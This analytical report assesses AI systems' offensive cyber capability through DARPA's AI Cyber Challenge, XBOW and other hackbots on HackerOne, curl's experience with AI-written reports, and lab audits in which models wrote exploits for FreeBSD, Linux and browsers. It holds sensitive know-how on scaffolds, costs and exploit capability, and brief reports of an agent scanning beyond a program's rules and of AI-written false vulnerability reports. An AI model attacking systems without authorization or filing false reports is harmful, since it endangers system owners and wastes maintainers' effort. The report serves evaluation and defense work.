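DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The affected program's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws.

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, program manager Carney put the discovery rate at 77%, because the organizers thought the final had included 70 planted flaws. They later corrected the total to 63. The systems had found 54 of the planted flaws, so the correction raised the discovery rate to 86% and the share of all planted flaws patched from 61% to 68%. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. The uncorrected figures still circulate, partly because Team Atlanta's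 report uses them.

The semifinal a year earlier had used five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. DARPA (2024) reported that competitors found one real bug, in SQLite.

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

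In the final, the discovery rate for planted flaws slightly more than doubled, and real finds per project rose from 0.2 to 0.75. The final also used new software and gave teams more generous support, so better models can't account for all of the improvement. But real finds kept pace with planted ones, which would be unlikely if the systems had only become better at spotting artificial flaws.

### What a real flaw cost

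The seven systems together spent about $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 18 real flaws gives just under $20,000 per flaw.

This is only an upper bound on the average computing cost, because the same money also paid for 54 planted finds and all the patches. Seven systems searched the same code, so they duplicated much of the work. Dividing the money evenly among all 72 flaws gives about $5,000 each. The winning system, Atlantis, also discarded some real flaws. In delta scans, it tested each crashing input on the older version of the program and dropped the input if that version crashed too, because a flaw already in the older version would earn no points.

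The bound covers only the cost of running the systems. It leaves out the $2 million each finalist received and the work of the people who later checked the findings. It would also rise if some of the 18 turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

DARPA's widely quoted figure of $152 is the average cost of one successful task, and Carney's slides count a proof, a patch, an assessed warning or a bundle as a success. At that price, $359,000 would buy about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' data imply only about 430 correct submissions after each team's duplicates are removed. The $152 figure probably includes many duplicates, since one system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without duplicates, the cost per success would be more than $800.

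### What decided the ranking, and what language models added

The table shows the final scores and spending. The flaw counts seem to mix planted and real ones, since FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, by the fourth-place team, includes six real flaws in its total of 28.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Total spending | Spending on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $103,300 | $29,400 |
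| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $39,600 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $31,800 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | $75,400 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | $57,800 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | $39,800 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | $7,800 | $700 |

42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner while spending less than a twentieth as much on language models. It finished sixth mainly because a bug in its submission software made it lose most of its patch points.

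Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap in scores. One challenge used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress around the time of that challenge, and the disk demands are a likely cause. Lacrosse's system never recovered after its central machine ran out of memory. Theori would have come second if it had submitted fewer wrong answers, and more than two thirds of its patches were wrong. A low score in this contest is therefore weak evidence of how capable the underlying language models were, just as a poor scaffold can make a model seem less skilled than it is in a controlled evaluation.

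To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on them without a language model. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the experiment three times.

| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fuzzing could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the competing systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |
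| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

More than half of the planted flaws therefore required no AI, so the headline 86% overstates what language models contributed. The organizers made some of the C flaws easy so that they could use them to test patching. Since the systems found 54 flaws altogether, they must have missed two that plain fuzzing could find.

Zhang and colleagues credit most of the extra 22 to language models, because nearly every team added them to its fuzzing while only a few teams made other major improvements. This evidence is indirect, and a cleaner experiment would run the same systems with the models switched off. But the kinds of flaws fit the explanation. Some could be reached only by an input that followed a complicated file format or survived decompression. Random changes rarely produce such an input, but a model can work one out by reading the code. The models still failed at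 some longer chains of reasoning, such as one that involved encrypting the input correctly.

Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system could see which lines had changed. Many controlled evaluations, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, also give models hints of this kind. The contest results suggest that such tests show models at their best. Attackers can sometimes get the same help, since anyone can read the latest changes to an open-source program, but they have no such hint for an unknown flaw in ten-year-old code.

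### What happened to the real flaws

The count of real flaws has grown since the award ceremony. Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched by the systems. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an article for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists 27 candidates, all of which engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced before reporting any to the maintainers. The three totals probably differ because of when people counted and which crashes they treated as the same flaw.

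A reproducible crash isn't necessarily a vulnerability, though. Some of the 27 had disappeared by the time the engineers tested them, because developers had changed the code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, had already found another. Others weren't security problems by the affected project's own definition. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office files, warn users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so a file that merely makes the library fail doesn't count. All four POI finds on Zhang and colleagues' list were failures of this kind.

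The valid-report rate for these finds is therefore 100% if every real crash counts as valid, and lower if only security flaws for the maintainers to fix count. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's security policy before reporting.

The finalists released their systems as open source and kept using them. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for flaws found and fixed in important software. By March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000. Woeste gives separate totals for some teams, and these may overlap with the 83. FuzzingBrain reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of those flaws and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in or around the Linux kernel.

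These later finds are good evidence that the systems could work outside the contest. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams first had to modify them to find real flaws instead of synthetic ones, handle a wider range of inputs and write readable reports. The later results therefore come from improved systems, and probably from newer language models as well.

### Did planted flaws predict real ones?

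Success at finding planted flaws broadly carried over to real ones. Systems that found most of the planted flaws also found real ones in heavily used software, and every team found at least one real flaw. Team Atlanta found the most flaws overall and the most real ones. However, nobody can calculate a success rate for real flaws, because nobody knows how many there were. The 18 that were found could be nearly all the real flaws the systems were capable of finding, or a tiny fraction of them.

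The comparison between languages is less clear. The figures from the fuzzing experiment imply that the systems found 90% to 95% of the planted flaws in C and 70% to 78% of those in Java. Even so, DARPA counted twice as many real finds in Java as in C, mostly because of PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files, which had nine of the 15 real Java flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list. The systems found real flaws in almost the same share of projects in each language, 6 of 14 in C and 4 of 10 in Java. Planted flaws seem to have been a fair guide to finding real ones in both languages.

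The planted flaws were a worse guide to patching. By the award ceremony, all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, and three came from systems that hadn't proved the flaw. None of the six real flaws in C had a patch, even though the systems had patched planted flaws about equally well in both languages. Six is a small sample, but chance alone probably doesn't explain why none of them had a patch.

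The planted and real flaws differed most in how serious they were. Ten of the 23 planted Java flaws were of types that could let an attacker run commands, reach files outside a permitted folder or make a program fetch something it shouldn't, but none of the 15 real Java flaws were. Fourteen of the real flaws made the program run out of memory or exceed its limit on nested calls, and the other made it look for a component that didn't exist. An attacker could perhaps use them to knock a service offline, but they offer no obvious way to break into a machine.

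Only two of the ten real flaws in C were clearly buffer overflows, the family that includes the photo website's caption problem. Four were arithmetic overflows, which happen when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it and are often harmless. The others included a memory leak and two cases in which the program shut itself down.

This doesn't show that the systems were bad at finding serious real flaws, because there may have been few left within reach of the harnesses. The contest drew its projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software since 2016. But anyone who predicted from the results on planted flaws that the systems would find real ways to run commands on a server would have been wrong in this contest.

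### How far a crash is from an attack

The contest covered only the early steps between finding a flaw and using it in an operation. A system earned full credit for a proof of concept and did not have to gain control of anything. The harness delivered the input directly to the vulnerable code, whereas an attacker has to get it there through the finished program. The systems also tested builds with extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. In an ordinary build, the same input might have no visible effect.

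This kind of search is cheap to run. The seven systems cost an average of roughly $1,000 each per challenge, which is the whole budget of an OC1 operation on RAND's scale and a tenth of an OC2 budget. A full run of the winning system cost about $103,000, well within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. Large expert teams spent two years developing these systems, but anyone can now download them. The contest therefore supports the claim that a professional with a modest budget can search popular software for crashes on a large scale. It doesn't show whether that person could turn the crashes into a break-in, and it doesn't measure uplift for beginners, because no human took part in the scored round.

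### How far models have moved since 2025

The finalists used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which are now far behind the best. In June 2026, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that the firm's engineers, working with GPT-5.5-Cyber and the maintainers of 19 projects, had found hundreds of bugs in one week. People did much of the checking, so the search wasn't fully automated, as it was in the contest.

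OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a closer comparison, an automated search of the Linux kernel that found 948 privilege-escalation vulnerabilities for $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built a working exploit for every one, at about $1,280 per flaw. OpenAI spent a little more than three times as much as the seven finalists and found more than 50 times as many real flaws. Every one was useful to an attacker, which was true of few if any of the contest's real finds. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the software was different and OpenAI used an unreleased model, but the contest's 18 real flaws are clearly no longer a sensible estimate of what AI can find.

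Patching seems to have improved less. When Zhang and colleagues tested two coding agents with 2025 models on the planted flaws, experts rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet later tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six real vulnerabilities in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without also changing the program's behavior. The six vulnerabilities were unusually complex and some of the prompts contained incorrect information, so the models may do better on routine fixes.

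## Autonomous agents on public bug bounty leaderboards

Hackers in a bug bounty choose their own targets, whereas every system in the DARPA contest searched the same programs. The company that owns a target decides whether a report is valid. An accepted report is good evidence of an AI system's skill, because the company has no stake in exaggerating it. A hacker's place in the rankings is weaker evidence, since it also depends on how many targets the hacker tries and how well defended those targets are.

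### How HackerOne keeps score

HackerOne runs bug bounty programs for other organizations and ranks the people who report flaws to them. Its main ranking uses reputation points, which HackerOne's *Reputation* explains.

| What happens to the report | Points |
|---|---|
| The program accepts it | +7 |
| Duplicate of a valid report that isn't yet fixed or public | +2 |
| "Informative": the program sees nothing it needs to act on | 0 |
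| "Not applicable" | −5, or 0 if the hacker withdraws it |
| Duplicate of a valid report that is already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| The program also pays a bounty | +10 to +50 extra |

A single report can therefore earn at most 57 points. A specialist who spends three months on 12 difficult flaws and gets a top bounty for each would earn 684 points, while a system that reports 100 minor flaws and never receives a bounty would earn 700.

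Hackers lose few points for wrong reports and none for reports marked "informative". If a program either accepts a hacker's reports or marks them "not applicable", the hacker gains points on average as long as more than 5 in 12 are accepted.

The choice of target matters too, because the extra points depend on how a bounty compares with the program's average. A $500 bounty can bring 50 points from a program that usually pays $200, but only 10 from one that usually pays $5,000. Other platforms have different rules. HackenProof's *Points Guide* gives 10 points for a resolved report of a low-severity flaw and 100 for a critical one, which would favor the specialist.

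According to HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*, its reputation points "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", so the company added two averages. Signal is the average number of points per report, from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average number of points per bounty. But according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*, duplicate, informative and withdrawn reports don't affect Signal, so a hacker can send many of them and still have an excellent score.

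### XBOW's route to first place

The company XBOW sells an AI system of the same name for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. In August 2024, its founder described an experiment with 104 new tasks in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024). Penetration testing firms wrote the tasks, and each had a hidden flag to capture. Five professional testers had 40 hours to solve as many as they could.

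XBOW and the most experienced tester, Federico Muttis, each solved 85% of the tasks. The next best tester solved 59%, and the five testers together solved 87.5%. Muttis did best on the hardest tasks, and XBOW came second. XBOW took 28 minutes for the whole set.

The experiment did not fully support the claim in the title. The tasks were puzzles, so everyone knew that each one contained a flaw. The human testers had only about 23 minutes per task on average, which suits a fast system better than a careful person. De Moor acknowledged that the setting was controlled and wrote that results on real web applications would come next.

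HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots* quotes XBOW's developers as saying they had reached 11th place on its US leaderboard after only 65 reports, 20 of them critical. XBOW took first place in the US in June 2025. According to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), it also reached first place worldwide for the second quarter shortly before the Black Hat security conference in early August.

By the time it led the US ranking, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives these outcomes, which add up to slightly less:

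| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Accepted and resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Awaiting a decision | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

The same article wrongly claims that program owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue. 245 reports ended up as informative or not applicable, and the programs accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports with a decision. XBOW's Signal would still be at least 6.1 out of 7 under HackerOne's current rules, because the duplicates and informative reports wouldn't count.

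Most of the 303 unresolved reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs, which accept reports but usually don't pay for them. People who hunt bugs for a living have less reason to search there, so XBOW probably faced weaker competition.

XBOW also lists the severity of its reports over 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were high or critical. The total of 885 is about ten reports a day, far more than one person could write up. It also exceeds the number of XBOW's reports that could have been valid, so the severity figures must include dozens that programs dismissed.

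XBOW lists the types of flaw it found but not how many there were of each. Some let an attacker run commands on a server, read its files or query its database. Others allow cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, cofounder Michiel Prins said that AI agents were consistently good at finding several of these types because a given input produces a predictable result. He said individual researchers still found most high-impact flaws. XBOW did find a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product, which affected more than 2,000 machines.

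### Choosing targets and checking finds

HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so XBOW's developers had to choose among them. They used language models and some manual work to extract each program's rules. They sometimes got the rules wrong, and one program that didn't allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. The developers then scored websites by features such as their login forms, defenses and technology. They also grouped sites with similar text or screenshots to avoid attacking many copies of the same site.

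AI agents searched the chosen sites, and validators, which can be language models or ordinary programs, checked what they found. To check for cross-site scripting, for example, an automated browser opens the page and detects whether the injected code runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, recommends checks that don't depend on AI. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes his warning against trusting language models when they report a vulnerability.

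XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. The team withdrew most of the reports in the "not applicable" row, saving XBOW 5 points per report. XBOW describes its vulnerability discovery as fully automated, but people helped select the targets and decided which reports to submit. The ranking therefore measured an AI system together with a team of experts.

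### Whether the ranking confirmed the 2024 claim

XBOW's first place partly settled whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, though Waisman wrote that it had "decisively answered" the question. XBOW found hundreds of real flaws in live websites without seeing their source code, and the sites' owners accepted the findings. This is much better evidence than 104 puzzles, because nobody had planted the flaws for XBOW to find.

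The 2024 claim was about skill on the same tasks, but competitors on the leaderboard don't all attempt the same tasks. XBOW could scan thousands of sites at once and give up on the difficult ones, so a human who did better on every site they both tried could still finish far behind. Thacker, an experienced bounty hunter, guessed that systems like XBOW could find perhaps 1% of the flaws in a well-defended live application, mostly simple ones.

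Agents looked much weaker when someone else chose the targets. The flaws in BountyBench had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested five agents with models from the first half of 2025. Without hints, the agents completed detection tasks worth only $5,855 in total. They completed $47,821 worth of patching tasks, which came with a description of the flaw.

A fairer comparison would put people and agents on the same live network, as a few teams have since done. HackerOne also decided that its leaderboard mixed different kinds of competitor, and on August 5, 2025, it announced that the leaderboard would distinguish individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives".

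XBOW's results support the claim that AI can find openings for an untargeted operation at the OC2 level of RAND's scale. OC2 includes capable groups that attack without a particular target in mind, and such a group could pick easy sites just as XBOW did. The results are weaker evidence about an OC3 gang that wants to get into one particular bank, because the gang can't switch to an easier one.

### GPT-5 in a better scaffold

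OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* rated the main version, gpt-5-thinking, about equal to the older o3 at hacking and below the company's High threshold. OpenAI had tested it on more than 100 public capture-the-flag puzzles and five simulated networks. In 30 attempts at each network, the model never succeeded without hints.

The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, solving one network twice. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking usually worked for a shorter time. If so, the test partly measured persistence, which a scaffold can increase by prompting the model to continue.

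Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, also tested GPT-5, allowing it 50 turns per challenge. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and wouldn't make it possible to find and exploit flaws useful in real operations. In its own account, Irregular added that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right path but then failed to follow it.

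Within days, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported very different results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. They had replaced the combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini in XBOW's scaffold with GPT-5.

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps needed for an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives among file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |
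| Share of the other setup's finds made in one run | 23% | 70% |

With GPT-5, XBOW also broke into nearly twice as many live HackerOne targets in the same time. If both percentages in the last row of the table refer to the same shared finds, GPT-5 found about three times as many flaws (70 / 23 ≈ 3). However, some of its false cross-site scripting finds passed the validator.

XBOW's scaffold gives a model tools designed for language models and assigns different agents to different types of flaw. A coordinator tracks what the agents have learned and decides what to try next. GPT-5 had much less support in OpenAI's tests, where it could run commands and use standard hacking tools.

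Still, this doesn't measure the elicitation gap. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 in a simple scaffold, while XBOW compared GPT-5 with Sonnet and Gemini in an elaborate one. To measure the gap, someone would have to run the same models on the same tasks in both scaffolds. XBOW also specializes in websites, whereas OpenAI's simulated networks required other skills. In addition, XBOW was advertising its product. OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds.

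But XBOW's results are hard to reconcile with Irregular's conclusion that GPT-5 wouldn't enable the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. In XBOW's scaffold, GPT-5 found and exploited such flaws on live websites, as Sonnet and Gemini had before it. The mistake was to treat the model's performance with modest help as a guide to what an attacker could do with it. Evaluators need to estimate what the model can do in the best scaffold an attacker could plausibly get.

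That scaffold can be simple. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web application. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours, and leading models found it only some of the time. A model running on local hardware found it every time, using a simple scaffold that went through the code file by file.

Some evaluators now take this into account. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of the best-performing scaffold. OpenAI's classification also changed. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking capability. Better models account for at least part of this change. XBOW (2026) found that GPT-5.5 without access to a target's source code outperformed GPT-5 with access.

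### Hackbots built by two people

In 2025 it was reasonable to discount XBOW's results somewhat, because few attackers could build such a scaffold. That discount became less reasonable in 2026. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) describe building their own system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. JD is a full-time cardiologist, though both were already skilled at finding flaws.

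Thacker and JD's bot produced 126 reports in about five months. Of these, 49 were critical, 39 high, 31 medium and 3 low, with 4 unrated. Programs had accepted or were still considering 77, closed 35 as duplicates and dismissed 14. The largest bounty was $15,000. Thacker and JD think a skilled hacker can now spend hundreds of dollars on AI to earn thousands.

The first version of the agent had the same weakness as GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests. It would spend 20 minutes on a target, accept the first plausible explanation for what it saw, and stop. Thacker and JD put it in a loop that turned each result into new tasks, but it wasted hours on targets with little to find. They solved this with another agent that watched the work and decided when to move on.

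The bot improved most when it could stay logged in to the sites it was testing. Many of the serious flaws were failures of access control, which let one user see or change another user's data. To recognize such a flaw, an agent has to work out who should be allowed to do what. That is harder than finding the predictable flaws Prins had listed a year earlier, so the finds are evidence of progress in more than the number of flaws found.

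Other people have built similar agents. In one night, Autonomous Cyber's FUZZ-E found three vulnerabilities that Thacker and JD considered impressive, two of which earned $5,000 and $4,580. Prins's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* also mentions CAI, an open-source framework for building such agents. But published success stories are a biased sample of how these agents perform.

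These agents often find flaws that somebody else has already reported. If every duplicate was of a valid report, duplicates made up 31% of the hackbot's apparently real finds and 32% of XBOW's. Duplicates still show that the agent can find real flaws, but they don't add to the number of flaws available to an attacker, and some may have been easy to find.

### curl and the flood of reports

The people who receive bug reports see the failures that builders of AI agents leave out of their own accounts. The best public record comes from curl, a program for transferring data. It runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. In the autumn of 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) that the project was receiving three or four security reports a week. He and six other experienced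 maintainers checked the reports, and each one could take hours or days.

Many of the reports that year were worthless AI-written descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In the end, curl stopped paying bounties from February 1, 2026.

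The reports then got much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the flood. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after money, but it can't be the whole explanation, because developers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw similar trends.

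In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring. AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months. But good reports also take time to check, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, recorded about ten arriving each day during one stretch that month.

The curl maintainers couldn't keep up, so from October 26 they asked people to submit low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to use those flaws. Node.js, another open-source project, instead limits reports from established HackerOne users whose Signal is below 1. A user whose reports are all either valid or "not applicable" has a Signal of 1 when half are valid.

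### How the valid-report rate changes a count

On November 5, 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, emailed curl to report 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

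Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counted as a low-severity vulnerability, so more of these reports would probably have qualified a year earlier.

Other searches of curl also yielded fewer confirmed vulnerabilities than initial findings. Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, notes that an earlier report from Anthropic's Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but AISLE says the search led to only one CVE. A Trail of Bits engineer, presumably using OpenAI's models, found 22 issues in a week. The project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote about them.

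The table compares three counts under a strict and a loose definition of a valid report. The XBOW percentages cover only the 886 reports with a decision. The strict column for the hackbot includes some reports still under review.

| Source | Reports | Accepted as new vulnerabilities | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, mid-2025 | about 1,060 | 433 (49%) | 641 (72%), including duplicates |
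| Thacker and JD's hackbot, 2026 | 126 | 77 (61%) | 112 (89%), including duplicates |
| OSS-Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 41 (91%), including ordinary bugs |

OSS-Scanner comes last under the strict definition and first under the loose one, so we can't compare counts of "valid" finds without knowing who judged them and what the judge was looking for. Its last place under the strict definition doesn't mean it is worse at hacking than the other two, because curl is heavily checked software and the others could look for neglected websites.

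The share of findings that are real also depends on the stage at which it is measured. About 80% of the hackbot's raw findings were false. A validator that tried to disprove each one reduced this to about 60%, yet 89% of the submitted reports were apparently real. If 60% was typical, 112 real findings would have come with 168 false ones, and people must have removed most of the false ones before submission. An amateur who couldn't tell real findings from false ones would have had a much worse record with the same bot.

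Even a very accurate model can produce mostly false reports, because serious flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 places where something could be wrong and 20 real vulnerabilities. A model that recognizes 90% of the vulnerabilities and raises a false alarm at only 1% of the other places will produce 18 true reports and about 100 false ones, a valid-report rate of 15%. If a validator then removes 90% of the false alarms and loses 10% of the true reports, about 16 true reports and 10 false ones remain. The rate rises to 62%, even though the number of true reports has hardly changed.

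At a valid-report rate of 15%, a maintainer has to check almost seven reports for every vulnerability. Attackers targeting open-source software can instead run each suspected exploit on their own copy and discard those that fail. A low valid-report rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is useless to attackers, unless the target is a live system.

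## Audits of operating systems and browsers by AI laboratories

Bug bounty rankings count accepted reports but leave out failed searches and their cost. A few AI companies have searched widely used software with their own models and published some of this missing information. Anthropic and OpenAI have also repeated a task with a newer model, which helps show how much of the result comes from the model.

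Google started earlier, with an agent called Big Sleep built by its Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind. In October 2024, Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in the database engine SQLite, which the developers fixed the same day, before it reached an official release. Google's team had chosen SQLite partly because a competitor in the DARPA semifinal had just found a milder bug there. The team also gave the agent a hint by showing it recent changes to the code and asking it to look for related problems that those changes had missed. By August 2025, Google had announced 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source programs. But Google said little in its announcements about how many searches had failed, so they were weak evidence of how reliably the agent worked.

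### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several weeks of searching for vulnerabilities with Anthropic's model. The researchers used a simple scaffold in which they put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected vulnerabilities, and produced either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing.

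The researchers pointed each run at a different file so that hundreds of runs wouldn't find the same flaw, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Another copy of the model then read each report and filtered out real but trivial bugs. Unlike CyberGym or ExploitBench, this search gave the model no known flaw to start from, and the model couldn't have memorized the answers because the flaws were new.

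One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that tracks which pieces of data another computer has received. Two small mistakes, each harmless alone, together let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary network connections.

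The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost up to 400 times as much. An amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could have paid for about 50 of those runs, and a professional with the OC2 budget of $10,000 for about 500. The professional would have had roughly even odds of including the successful run, or better odds if the model had ranked the right file near the top.

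The same numbers also limit the claim, because the worst flaw found in a thousand runs lets an attacker crash a server but not break into it. In FFmpeg, a video-processing program, several hundred runs costing about $10,000 found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. In a program that runs virtual machines, the model found a way for one customer's machine to corrupt the host computer's memory but couldn't build a working exploit, a kind of failure that is useful to know about but rarely published.

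### Exploits for FreeBSD, Linux and browsers

In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running the service. The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours, with no human help after the first request. The flaw is an overflow, like the photo website's caption problem, and the defenses that normally stop this kind of flaw happened not to cover that code.

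An outside research company had shown that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw with human guidance. Mythos Preview needed no expert at this step, which is a bigger change for amateurs than for experts, for whom the older model was already nearly good enough. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They don't say how many engineers tried, so this shows that such uplift is possible but not how common it is.

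The Linux kernel was harder to exploit. The model found many memory flaws there, including many that an attacker could trigger over a network. But in several thousand scans it never turned one into a working remote exploit, because the kernel has several layers of defense. It did write nearly a dozen privilege escalation exploits, which chained two, three or four vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

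At a 2026 security conference, Carlini said that he had used Anthropic's coding tool to find several remotely exploitable overflows in the Linux kernel, a type of flaw he had never found before. One had been there for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. This is strong evidence that the tool helps an expert find flaws. However, turning a flaw that an expert considers remotely exploitable into an exploit that works against a defended machine can still take much more work.

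Mythos Preview also found and exploited flaws in every major browser. For several browsers, it found the necessary ways to read and write memory and combined them without help. The researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. One result was a web page that would let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel on any visitor's computer. Because the researchers helped, this result is evidence of what experts can do with the model. The kernel and FreeBSD exploits are better evidence of what the model can do alone.

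Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. The company instead published hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for many of the documents describing the flaws. When it releases a document, anyone can check the text against its hash to confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. Readers will still have to judge whether the flaw was serious.

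### Mythos Preview compared with Opus 4.6

Anthropic ran the two models on some of the same targets. In one experiment, the models tried to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. In another, they made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

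| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes in grades 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes in grade 3 | 1 | a few, including grade 4 |
| Complete control (grade 5) | 0 | 10 |

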